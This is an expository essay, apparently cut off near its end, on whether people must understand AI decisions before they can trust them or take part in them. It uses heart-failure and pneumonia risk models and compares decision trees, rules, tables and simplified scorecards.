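# Comprehensible AI Decisions as a Condition of Trust and Participation

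## What it means to understand an AI decision, to trust it and to take part in it

Comprehensible AI is artificial intelligence whose decisions the people concerned can understand. Much of the interest in it rests on the claim that these people must be able to understand an AI system's decisions before they can trust the system or take an informed part in what it decides. Alex Freitas, a computer scientist, argued along these lines about models that sort cases into classes. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, reads the European Union's AI Act as similarly linking explainability to trust, and also to people's right to a legal remedy.

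A cardiologist enters the age, weight, symptoms and medicines of a patient with heart failure into a program, which estimates a 34% chance of death within a year. The doctor has to decide whether to propose a riskier treatment, and the patient whether to accept it. Neither can see how the program reached that figure, so if the patient asks why it is so high, the doctor can only guess. According to the claim that trust and participation require comprehensible AI decisions, neither has a proper basis for trusting the figure or takes an informed part in any decision based on it.

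### From patient records to a risk score

Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) built such a program in *What is Interpretable?*, using the records of 30,389 heart-failure patients, 18.8% of whom had died within a year. Each record had 31 features, including age, body mass index, shortness of breath and the drugs the patient was taking.

The program contains a classification model, which assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "dies within the year" and "survives". The model itself gives a probability, and a person chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as high-risk. To train the model, a learning algorithm repeatedly runs patients with known outcomes through it, compares the output with what happened, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Lahav and colleagues used a neural network with two layers of 100 and 20 nodes, in which each node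 adds up weighted inputs and passes the result on. With 31 inputs, the network has roughly 5,000 weights. Although this is tiny by current standards, nobody can find the reason for a prediction by reading the weights, even when all of them are available.

Researchers test the model on patients whose records were not used to train it. The share of correct answers is a poor measure here, because a model that predicted survival for every patient would be right 81% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore also draw pairs of patients, one who died and one who lived, and measure how often the model gives the higher score to the one who died. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The network of Lahav and colleagues reached about 0.73, so it ranked roughly one in four such pairs the wrong way round. This figure describes the model's performance over many patients and can't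 be used to explain why this particular patient got 34%.

### Understanding the model and understanding the decision

Understanding how a model behaves in general, for instance which features weigh most across all patients, is different from understanding what drove one patient's score. A doctor may know that age usually counts for most and still not know that this patient's score comes mainly from a missing prescription. The literature calls explanations of the whole model global and explanations of a single decision local. The system that Lahav and colleagues built offered doctors both. It gave them facts about the data and the accuracy, along with simplified decision trees for each band of risk. For a single patient, it had a screen on which they could change a feature and see how the score changed.

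Knowing how something works is also different from knowing what it is for. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls the first mechanistic understanding and the second functional understanding. Most doctors have a functional understanding of every program they use. The argument is about mechanistic understanding.

Developers can supply it in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which people can read directly, such as a short set of rules or a points score. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, call this explainability "by design". Developers can also take a black-box model, whose workings people cannot follow because they are too complex or the owner keeps them secret, and use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common method makes many slightly varied copies of the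 patient's record, feeds them to the network and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The doctor then sees how much weight the sum gives to each factor, such as age or breathlessness.

But the weighted sum is a second model, and it may fit the network badly. An explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that produced the output. In *Nachvollziehbare KI*, a German white paper on comprehensible AI, Samek and Schmid warn that explanations from outside the model are not always faithful, but note that they are the only kind available for commercial systems with a closed model. They also warn against relying too much on readable forms, since most readers cannot follow a decision tree or a regression with a great many variables.

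Understanding also depends on the reader. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation by what it contributes to the understanding of a representative member of a target group, in a given context and for a given goal. The paper reserves "comprehensibility" for a system's ability to present information in a human-understandable format, though usage in the field is unsettled. A system could have that ability and its actual users could still misunderstand it. A stricter sense is more useful for the claim about trust and participation, because it calls a system comprehensible only if its intended users understand it well enough to predict, check or dispute what it does. A points score can meet this standard for the cardiologist but not for the patient.

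### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Trust is a person's attitude that a system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) adds that trust requires risk, a condition many questionnaires ignore. The person must see that the system could be wrong and that the error would do harm, and must accept that risk. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a person may trust a system that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a judge who puts great trust in a racist risk assessment and an elderly driver who will not trust a navigation system that works perfectly well.

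Reliance is whether a person acts on the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can rely on what they distrust. A doctor with a full waiting room may follow a score she does not much believe in, and a colleague who thinks highly of the program may never open it. Predicting their behaviour from a questionnaire about trust would give the wrong answer for both.

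Philosophers often mean something richer by trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes it as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment, which is why people feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret but only annoyed when a light bulb fails. It is doubtful whether anyone can trust software in this sense, and explaining the software would hardly help. The claim that trust depends on comprehensibility is therefore worth testing only with the thinner notion of trust.

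Suppose the model advises the doctor whether to refer each of 100 patients, and the doctor later learns the right answer for each. The counts are invented.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Following the system's wrong advice, as the doctor did in 12 cases, is overreliance. Rejecting its correct advice, as the doctor did in 10, is underreliance. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly, so the doctor makes 78 right decisions, two fewer than the model would have made alone. A colleague who followed 78 of the 80 correct recommendations and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones would also have followed 82 in all, but 94 of her decisions would be right. The rate at which people follow a system's advice is easy to measure, but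 it is therefore close to worthless as a sign of whether they use the system well.

Even the full table doesn't show what the doctor thought before she saw the advice. She would have got some of the 70 right anyway. Raees and Papangelis describe measures that deal with this by recording a first decision before the advice appears. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the first decision differs from the advice, and count how often the person switches when the advice is right and how often she keeps her decision when the advice is wrong.

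The colleague behaves like someone with calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Calibrated trust requires telling cases apart, so an average level of confidence is not enough. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of people than for others. A user who knows which groups these are can justifiably trust the model for them and ignore it for everyone else.

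Trust can also match performance by coincidence. In another of their examples, a well-funded company builds a good model and an attractive interface, and the user trusts the model because of the interface. They call such trust unwarranted and propose testing for it by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, and counts trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

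*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour that is typically unintentional. One source of it is automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes its formal definition of the bias from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two errors. In an error of commission, a doctor follows a program's high score even though the patient's chart contradicts it. In an error of omission, she misses a patient in trouble because the program raised no alarm. An explanation might counter the bias by giving her something to check. It might equally strengthen the bias if she mistakes a plausible list of reasons for a check that somebody has already made.

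### Two ways of taking part

The doctor takes part in the decision as the professional who makes it with the system, and the patient as the person it affects. Cheon makes the same division in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, where the purpose of explanations is to serve both the autonomy of decision-makers and the warranted trust of the people who receive the decisions.

The doctor and the patient need different information, often at different times. Before the decision, the doctor needs to see within a few minutes whether 34% makes medical sense for this patient. The patient may not ask questions until after a refusal, when she will want to know which facts about her counted, whether they were correct and what would have changed the result. Their risks also differ. In Jacovi and Miller's example of credit scoring, the loan officer fears a default and the applicant fears an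 undeserved refusal. An explanation that satisfies the officer may not help the applicant, who has probably never seen it.

### Four claims in one

Taken apart, the claim has four links:

1. Understanding a system raises people's trust in it.
2. Understanding makes their reliance better placed, so that they follow right advice and reject wrong advice more often.
3. Understanding lets professionals correct the system.
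4. Understanding lets affected people dispute a decision.

Writers on the subject tend to treat these as the same thing, and so use evidence for one as evidence for the others. Kästner and colleagues named the link to trust the "Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis" and collected a dozen statements of it from the research literature, including one that explainability is a "pre-requisite" for practitioners' trust. They also give reasons why the hypothesis might fail. A person's trust may already be as high as it can go. The explanation may be too technical to use. Or it may expose a fault, in which case trust falls, as it should, while reliance improves. That would count as a failure in a study that measured only trust. Conversely, a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can raise trust and add to the 12 in the table.

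Correcting the system can mean overriding one score or repairing the model, and the two require different levels of understanding. A doctor who notices that somebody entered the wrong drug can override the score without knowing how the model works. Some faults in the model itself can also be recognised without looking inside it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, an error whose likely cause is easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Buijsman expects most errors to be subtler, and explanations to matter more for those.

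Buijsman distinguishes disputes about the facts behind a decision from disputes about the reasoning. A patient who thinks the program relied on an old blood test needs to know what data it used. If the patient accepts the facts but thinks the conclusion is wrong, they need to know how the program reached it, and for this Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and known biases gives people grounds for opposing its use altogether, but does little to help someone with a complaint about one decision.

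### What "before" commits the claim to

A few exceptions do not refute the claim that understanding an AI system helps people trust it, because that claim is about averages. But one case of well-founded trust without understanding is enough to refute the claim that people must understand a system before they can trust it.

Samek and Schmid offer the guide dog as a candidate. Nobody knows in detail how it recognises a zebra crossing, yet its owner can trust it because the trainers prepared it well and it does its job reliably. The owner may be relying on the trainers' understanding, but that is an understanding of how they taught and tested the dog, and developers can know as much about a black-box model. Jacovi and Miller describe the same basis for trusting software. People may trust a doctor for the studies she cites or for her long record of correct diagnoses, and they can also trust a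 model because of its record, test results or experts' verdict. The record must come from cases similar to those in which the model will be used. If the cardiologist's patients are much older than the 30,389 patients in the training data, or take newer drugs, a good test result is a weaker reason for trust.

It is disputed whether trust of this sort is really trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability is necessary only for kinds of trust that do not suit AI. The philosopher Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defended Baron. Truong, Puranam and Testlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that trust may have to come before explanation, since explanation is sometimes impossible.

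Baron and Robertson seem to be right, at least where the record is long and the cases stay the same. If so, trust in an AI decision does not require that the decision be comprehensible. Comprehensibility still matters for correcting and disputing decisions, because a record of accuracy can give the patient a good reason to accept the 34% but cannot help her find out whether the program went wrong in her case.

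## One diagnosis written as a tree, as rules and as a table

Researchers mostly judge classification models by accuracy alone. Freitas (2013), in *Comprehensible classification models*, argues that they should also ask whether users can understand the model. The paper compares how comprehensible five kinds of model are: decision trees, classification rules, decision tables, nearest-neighbour classifiers and Bayesian network classifiers.

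Freitas's main reason is that users often need to understand a model before they will trust its predictions and act on them. This need is greatest when a prediction surprises them. If a program's diagnosis contradicts a doctor's own, for example, she will want reasons before she changes the treatment.

Sometimes the user must also explain a decision to someone else. A lender that refuses a loan may have a legal duty to justify the refusal, and "the model gave you a low score" is a weak justification. In research, the model may matter more than its predictions. A biologist who trains a classifier on proteins may mainly want to know which properties of the proteins it uses, because that helps in choosing the next experiment.

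Freitas's remaining reason is that data change after training. Suppose a hospital switches to a more sensitive blood test. A model trained on the old results will keep applying the old threshold, and its good accuracy was measured on patients who had the old test. Someone who can read the model can see which of its rules use the blood test and correct them. With a black-box model, the hospital may notice the problem only after many errors.

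These reasons are fairly independent of one another. The lender's legal duty would remain even if explanations didn't affect trust, and the biologist's interest has little to do with trust. Freitas also concedes that some users need only accuracy. A company that filters junk mail, for example, can probably do without knowing why a message was marked as junk. Freitas therefore treats comprehensibility as a second criterion beside accuracy, with its importance depending on the use.

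### The same patient, two answers

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a path ends in a class. Classification rules are separate if-then statements. Freitas compares the two for one disease, using a tree with six paths and a set of three rules. The example below has the same structure but invented medical details. It uses four facts about a patient: whether she smokes, has a chronic cough, has a positive blood test, and is old or young.

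The rules are:

1. If the patient smokes and has a chronic cough, then disease.
2. If the blood test is positive and the patient is old, then disease.
3. Otherwise, no disease.

The tree is:

- Smoker?
  - Yes: chronic cough?
    - Yes: **disease**
    - No: blood test?
      - Negative: **no disease**
      - Positive: age?
        - Old: **disease**
        - Young: **no disease**
  - No: blood test?
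    - Negative: **no disease**
    - Positive: **no disease**

The last two paths end in the same class, which is common in trees that a computer has learned. Among the non-smokers, perhaps 1% of those with a negative test were ill and 30% of those with a positive one. The algorithm keeps the question about the test because the risks differ, though both are below a cut-off of 50%.

Suppose an old non-smoker has a positive blood test. In the tree, her first answer leads to the blood test and her second to "no disease". The first rule does not apply to her but the second does, so the rules give "disease". The four facts allow 16 combinations, and the tree and the rules agree on 14 of them. They disagree only about old non-smokers with a positive test, with or without a cough.

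To match the rules, the tree must also include a question about age for these patients, which gives it seven paths. No other order of questions gives fewer. Whichever fact comes first, one answer leaves three facts to check, which takes at least four paths, and the other leaves two, which takes at least three. The tree needs this many because it has to repeat the questions about blood test and age under both smokers and non-smokers, while the second rule can be stated once because each rule stands alone.

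*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) states that any tree of depth L, meaning one with at most L questions in a row, is equivalent to a set of at most 2^(L−1) rules with L conditions each. However, some rule sets of that size are not equivalent to any tree of the same depth. The seven-path tree has depth four, so it needs at most eight rules. It needs only two, because just three of its paths end in "disease", and two of these differ only in facts that don't affect the outcome, so they merge into the second rule.

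The repetition also makes the tree easier to misread. For an old patient with a positive test, the reader has to check whether she smokes, although the diagnosis is the same either way. The reader could easily conclude that smoking matters for her. Freitas lists such irrelevant questions and repeated branches as drawbacks of trees, and suggests converting the tree into rules and then pruning them. Freitas also counts the tree's graphical layout and its ability to leave out unneeded attributes as advantages.

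Rules can also cause problems when they overlap. An old smoker with a cough and a positive test satisfies both of the first two rules. This is harmless here because both lead to "disease". If they led to different classes, the model would need an order of priority. The fifth rule in a list would then mean "if none of the first four applies, and ...", and people who read it by itself would misunderstand it.

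A decision table removes the overlap by giving every patient exactly one row. For the three rules, a full table has 16 rows. Merging those in which a fact makes no difference, marked with a dash, leaves seven:

| Smoker | Chronic cough | Blood test | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | – | Disease |
| Yes | No | Positive | Old | Disease |
| Yes | No | Positive | Young | No disease |
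| Yes | No | Negative | – | No disease |
| No | – | Positive | Old | Disease |
| No | – | Positive | Young | No disease |
| No | – | Negative | – | No disease |

The old non-smoker with the positive test is in the fifth row. The columns always come in the same order, so a reader can look her up quickly and check that nobody has been left out. But with ten yes-or-no facts, the full table has 1,024 rows, and even after merging it may not fit on a page.

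Freitas discusses two other kinds of model. One, the nearest-neighbour classifier, finds the most similar past patients and predicts whatever most of them had. Those patients are the justification for the prediction: "of the five people most like you, four were ill". This is easy to grasp, but the doctor has to accept the program's measure of similarity, which is hard to judge when there are many attributes.

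A Bayesian classifier starts from how common the disease is and adjusts the odds for each fact. If one person in ten has the disease, the odds are 1 to 9. A positive test multiplies them by 4, old age by 1.5 and not smoking by 0.6, which makes them 3.6 to 9, or a probability of about 29%. As in an additive risk model, the doctor can see how much each fact raised or lowered the estimate. The simplest version, naive Bayes, assumes that the facts are independent of one another among the ill and also among the healthy. More general Bayesian networks drop that assumption and use arrows to connect related facts, but users may think the arrows show causes.

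### Which form people read best

Freitas relies on a few experiments with conflicting results. In the most careful one, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues gave 51 users the same kinds of decision as tables, trees and rules. The users classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. All were business students with no experience of any of the three forms, so the result may mostly reflect what a beginner can pick up in a few minutes.

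Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) instead showed students pairs of models, produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms, and asked which was easier to understand. The students found trees easier than lists of rules. Freitas says there were 100 students, while Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, say there were 50. Freitas also reports an investment game with 67 users whose results favoured trees over tables, the reverse of what Huysmans and colleagues found.

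The disagreement isn't very surprising, since the experiments used different tasks and measured different things. A table is good for looking up a case when all the facts are known. A tree may be better for someone who learns the facts one at a time, as a doctor does when she questions a patient. Asking people which of two models they understand better measures their opinion, which may differ from how well they can use the models.

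Halverson (1993), in *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables for programming rule-based expert systems*, found a gap between preference and performance among 30 undergraduates over eight weeks. After four weeks, they covered the possible cases more consistently when they wrote decision tables. After eight weeks, their if-then rules were more complete and more correct than their tables, but they preferred the tables. These students were writing models, which is harder than reading them. Still, a questionnaire alone would have favored tables, even though the students' rules were better by then.

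*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) later found the same gap. It gave 30 participants explanations of an automated agent's behaviour in ordinary language, as maps of important features or as decision trees. Participants liked language best and trees least, and trees took them longest. But they made fewer consecutive mistakes with trees, probably because a tree helped them see why their last decision had been wrong. They performed better with language than with feature maps, so their preferences were of some use as a guide, but did not reflect the one advantage of trees.

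Researchers have since extended the comparison to rules and weighted sums, but have not settled it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) points out that weights show which attributes have the most influence but not what would change the decision, whereas a rule gives the threshold at which the decision changes. A patient who wants to know whether losing five kilos would take her out of the high-risk group needs that threshold, while a doctor who wants to know what the model mainly depends on may be better off with the weights.

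### Why a smaller model is not always easier

Freitas regards a model's size as a poor measure of its comprehensibility. Many learning algorithms prefer smaller models, counting the leaves of a tree (where its paths end) or the conditions in a set of rules, but these counts don't reflect what the model contains. A tree about familiar symptoms gets the same score as an equally large one about meaningless codes. Freitas also cites doctors who rejected trees because they were too simple. A tree that diagnoses a serious illness from one question is extremely easy to follow, but a doctor who normally considers ten things may not take something so simple seriously.

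The experimental evidence for size is stronger than this suggests. Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models. Freitas describes that study as finding the opposite effect, but *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues) and *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) both report a decline with larger models. Allahyari and Lavesson also found that more complex models were harder to understand in at least some cases.

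The 2016 experiment by Piltaver and colleagues is the most detailed on trees. They used a data set of 101 animals, described by features such as feathers and number of legs, so that everyone would know the subject. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. When asked to compare two trees, over 90% of respondents found one with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. Across 11 trees, the correlation between the number of leaves and the average rating of difficulty was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

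On that evidence, counting leaves works very well for ratings of whole small trees, but people seldom need the whole tree. Their answer times and the difficulty they reported depended most on how far down the tree they had to go. In the simplest task, classifying an animal, going deeper increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16. A large tree can therefore be easier for most patients than a smaller one if it deals with the common cases near the top and the smaller one puts them at the bottom.

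Respondents also strongly preferred a graphical tree to the same tree in plain text, and trees with meaningful names to trees with random ones. They were split between those who preferred two answers per question and those who preferred three. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) similarly found that people rated the output of a medical risk model as more interpretable when it was simplified than when it was shown as raw rules. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI experts and other participants.

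An explanation can also be too short. A rejected applicant who is told only that the loan was too long may reasonably wonder what else counted. Liedeker and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit-risk model that named one, two or three features. Participants rated one-feature explanations understandable in fewer than 75% of their answers, compared with more than 80% for two or three features, and two did slightly better than three. They found enough detail in one feature in only about 35% of answers, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three.

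Fürnkranz and colleagues asked whether longer rules might be more convincing. They collected about 3,000 judgements from online workers on the plausibility of rules of different lengths. The workers showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas a weak preference for longer ones. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Each extra condition can only reduce the number of patients a rule covers, yet it may make the rule seem more plausible. Aiming for acceptance would therefore favour longer rules even when the added conditions only make them seem more plausible, which is a good reason not to make acceptance the aim.

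### What gets lost when a readable model shrinks

A model can be fully open and still too long to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) start from a model for loan defaults, a single equation that raises each of 42 features to some power and multiplies the results. No loan officer could use it to explain a refusal. The researchers therefore simplify models of this kind step by step on four financial data sets, and test how well each simpler form predicts and how closely it matches the original.

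The first step, pruning, drops the features with the smallest exponents, since these usually change the score least. Pruning barely reduced predictive performance. The loan-default model, for instance, could shrink to a statement about seven features, such as high total interest and a long time since the last payment. Further steps replace exact values with yes-or-no conditions, and either replace exact weights with points or remove the weights.

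Their example has three risk factors for credit-card default: using a large share of one's credit limit, having worked for only a short time, and being young. Their exponents in the equation, ignoring signs, are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. A scorecard turns these into 5, 3 and 1 points and flags anyone with at least 6. A tally counts the factors and flags anyone with at least 2. An older applicant with high credit use and a short work history gets 8 points and a tally of 2, so both methods flag her. A young applicant with a short work history and low credit use gets 4 points and a tally of 2, so only the tally flags him. Both methods come from the same equation and are about equally easy to follow, but he gets the loan only under the scorecard.

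Another simplification keeps the exact values but treats all exponents as equally large. Lumadjeng and colleagues show how to predict the damage in advance. If the three factors vary independently and by the same amount (on a logarithmic scale), the correlation between the original and the simplified score is

ρ = (1.4 + 0.9 + 0.4) / (√(1.4² + 0.9² + 0.4²) × √3) ≈ 0.91.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of applicants that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For data with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of ρ = 0.91 between the scores gives τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ ≈ 0.73. This means the scores put about one pair in seven in opposite orders, which is a lot if the bank lends only to the best-ranked applicants.

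The simplified model may still predict defaults well, because some of the changes correct errors and others introduce them. In the four data sets, agreement with the original often fell faster than predictive performance. So a bank can use the short rule as its model and honestly explain decisions with it. But if it keeps using the long equation and shows customers the short rule, the explanation may be wrong for some of them, even though the rule is accurate on average.

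Lumadjeng and colleagues also asked finance and risk professionals and AI researchers to assess the forms. Participants found the simplified versions easier to read, but their preferred form varied with their professional background. Loan officers may therefore prefer a different form from the one a model's developers like best.

### Rules that go in the expected direction

Freitas recommends monotonicity constraints to make models more acceptable without making them smaller. A model is monotonic in a factor if raising that factor, with everything else unchanged, can only move the prediction in one direction. For instance, more errors on a memory test should never lower a person's estimated risk of dementia. But if the data happen to include a few healthy people who did badly on the test, a learning algorithm may produce a rule that lowers the estimated risk for bad results. With a constraint,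 the developer specifies which direction is allowed, and the algorithm discards conditions that go the other way.

Freitas's evidence comes from work by Michael Pazzani and colleagues, who learned rules for dementia screening with and without such constraints. They showed the rules to neurologists and asked how willing they would be to use them. On average, the neurologists were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were also at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones.

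In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues propose measuring agreement with expert knowledge, which they call justifiability, as a separate criterion alongside accuracy and comprehensibility. The separation is useful because a rule can be comprehensible but not justifiable. For example, a rule that grants loans only to people with low incomes is easy to understand, but no banker could defend it.

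However, a constraint can make the model wrong if the knowledge behind it is wrong or incomplete. Many medical risks rise at both ends of a scale. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a model that can only raise its risk estimate as pressure rises will misjudge very low pressure. If the experts share a false belief, the constraint builds it into the model, and the model's output will then seem to confirm it.

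This is hard to reconcile with two of Freitas's own reasons for wanting comprehensible models, which are that they can provide new insight and that users need reasons when an output surprises them. A rule that contradicts what experts believe may be either an error or a discovery, and an expert who accepts only rules that go in the expected direction will reject both. The neurologists' willingness to use a rule shows that it fits what they know, but not whether it is true of the patients.

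### From preferring a model to rightly trusting it

Most of this evidence is about which models people like, read quickly or are willing to use. Freitas needs it to support a conclusion about trust, and trust is worth having only if it is deserved. The step from this evidence to deserved trust is weaker than it looks. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) warns that it may be possible to manipulate people's trust separately from a model's accuracy, and that what people think they know can differ from what they do know. In the experiment by Liedeker and colleagues, the credit-risk network was right only 67% of the time, but most participants still found its explanations understandable. Their response was reasonable, because nobody had asked them to judge how good the model was.

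The diagnosis example has the same problem. A doctor can read the six-path tree and the three rules in a minute or so, and might like either. Both are also monotonic, since smoking, coughing, a positive test and old age can only move a patient towards "disease". But one of them is wrong about every old non-smoker with a positive test, so a doctor who trusted whichever she found easier to read could misdiagnose those patients.

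Freitas replies that reading a model lets people check it. The neurologists could reject a bad rule because they could see it. This is a better argument than the one from preference, but it needs a reader who knows enough to recognise a fault and who looks for one. The results of Piltaver and colleagues suggest that looking is the harder part. When they asked whether a tree agreed with a given statement, 96% of answers were correct. When respondents had to find an unusual property themselves, such as that some birds in the tree cannot fly, only 73% were correct. Data-mining experts got 89% of these right and students 64%. The trees were small and about animals, whereas a doctor looking for an odd rule in a model of heart failure has a harder job and less time.

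A reader's trust in a comprehensible model is justified to the extent that she would have noticed if the model had been bad. This is close to Jacovi and Miller's test of making a model worse to see whether trust falls. None of the experiments on trees, rules and tables did that or measured reliance. They show that some people can use some small models accurately, which is a precondition for checking them.

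Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy may disagree about a small group of patients, and their accuracy figures won't reveal it. Because the doctor can read both the tree and the rules, she can find out exactly which patients these are, in this case old non-smokers with a positive test. She can then ask the hospital how many of them turned out to be ill, and trust whichever model the records support.

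## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Checking a model against hospital records can also mislead. In the mid-1990s, American records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of rules they could read.

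### Sending low-risk patients home

The researchers belonged to the University of Pittsburgh's Cost-Effective Health Care project, which aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the average cost of hospital care at 18 to 28 times that of home care.

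In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. The records had 46 features, including age, existing diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings. The models included a neural network with about 600 weights, sets of if-then rules, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.

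The project's doctors worried far more about labeling a patient low-risk who then died than about labeling a survivor high-risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, report that the doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labeled low-risk to die. The rule-learning program met this target when the researchers counted each such death as 30 times as bad as labeling a survivor high-risk. It then labeled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died, but classified only 45% of all test patients correctly. A version that treated both errors alike classified 90% correctly, but it labeled almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died.

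*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later reported the asthma rule. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist now at Microsoft Research, had worked on the project. On one of its datasets, the rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

Because pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. Early, intensive treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of them would die at home and 5% in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die in hospital. The records would include the 5% and the 11%, but not the 20%, which is the figure needed to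 decide whether to send asthma patients home.

Cooper and colleagues had recognized the general problem in 1997. All their patients were in hospital, so they stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The assumption fails for patients with asthma. To collect data that didn't depend on it, doctors would have had to send patients home at random, including very sick ones, and the researchers rejected that as unethical.

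### Why the project did not use the neural network

The rule-learning program had picked up the asthma pattern, so the neural network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew several ways to handle it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they did not know of. Caruana and colleagues suggest pregnancy as an example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also get extra care, a network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home, and nobody could discover this by reading the network's 600 weights.

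The project therefore chose logistic regression. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but here somebody could simply change the number.

How much accuracy is lost by rejecting the neural network depends on the data, and for the pneumonia patients the loss was very small. On the project's other dataset, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks pairs of cases, of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 pneumonia patients, the gap was only about 0.02. The differences were even smaller in the 1997 comparison. When each model picked out the same share of patients as likely survivors, the error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that distinguishing another model's performance from that of logistic regression would take about 450,000 patients on average.

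The rule sets in the 1997 comparison, the readable alternative, were also large, with between 90 and 427 rules. A reader could catch a bad rule because each one can be understood on its own, but first had to notice it among all the others.

### A curve for every feature

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a model that was both readable and accurate. It is a type of generalised additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s. Ordinary logistic regression gives a feature like age one weight, so ten more years add as much to the risk score at 30 as at 80. A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve instead. Rudin and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that points scores are a special case of generalised additive models.

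Caruana and colleagues also allow terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature and gives the points a patient gets for her value xⱼ. Each fᵢⱼ adds points for a combination of two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A total of zero means even odds. Every extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, and every extra 0.4 points by about 1.5.

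All the curves start flat. The program takes one feature, say age, and fits a very small decision tree to find age ranges where the current predictions are too high or too low. It adds a small part of the correction to the age curve, then moves to the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (2026), a study from Ontario, describes this use of small trees in the explainable boosting machine, a current version of the model.

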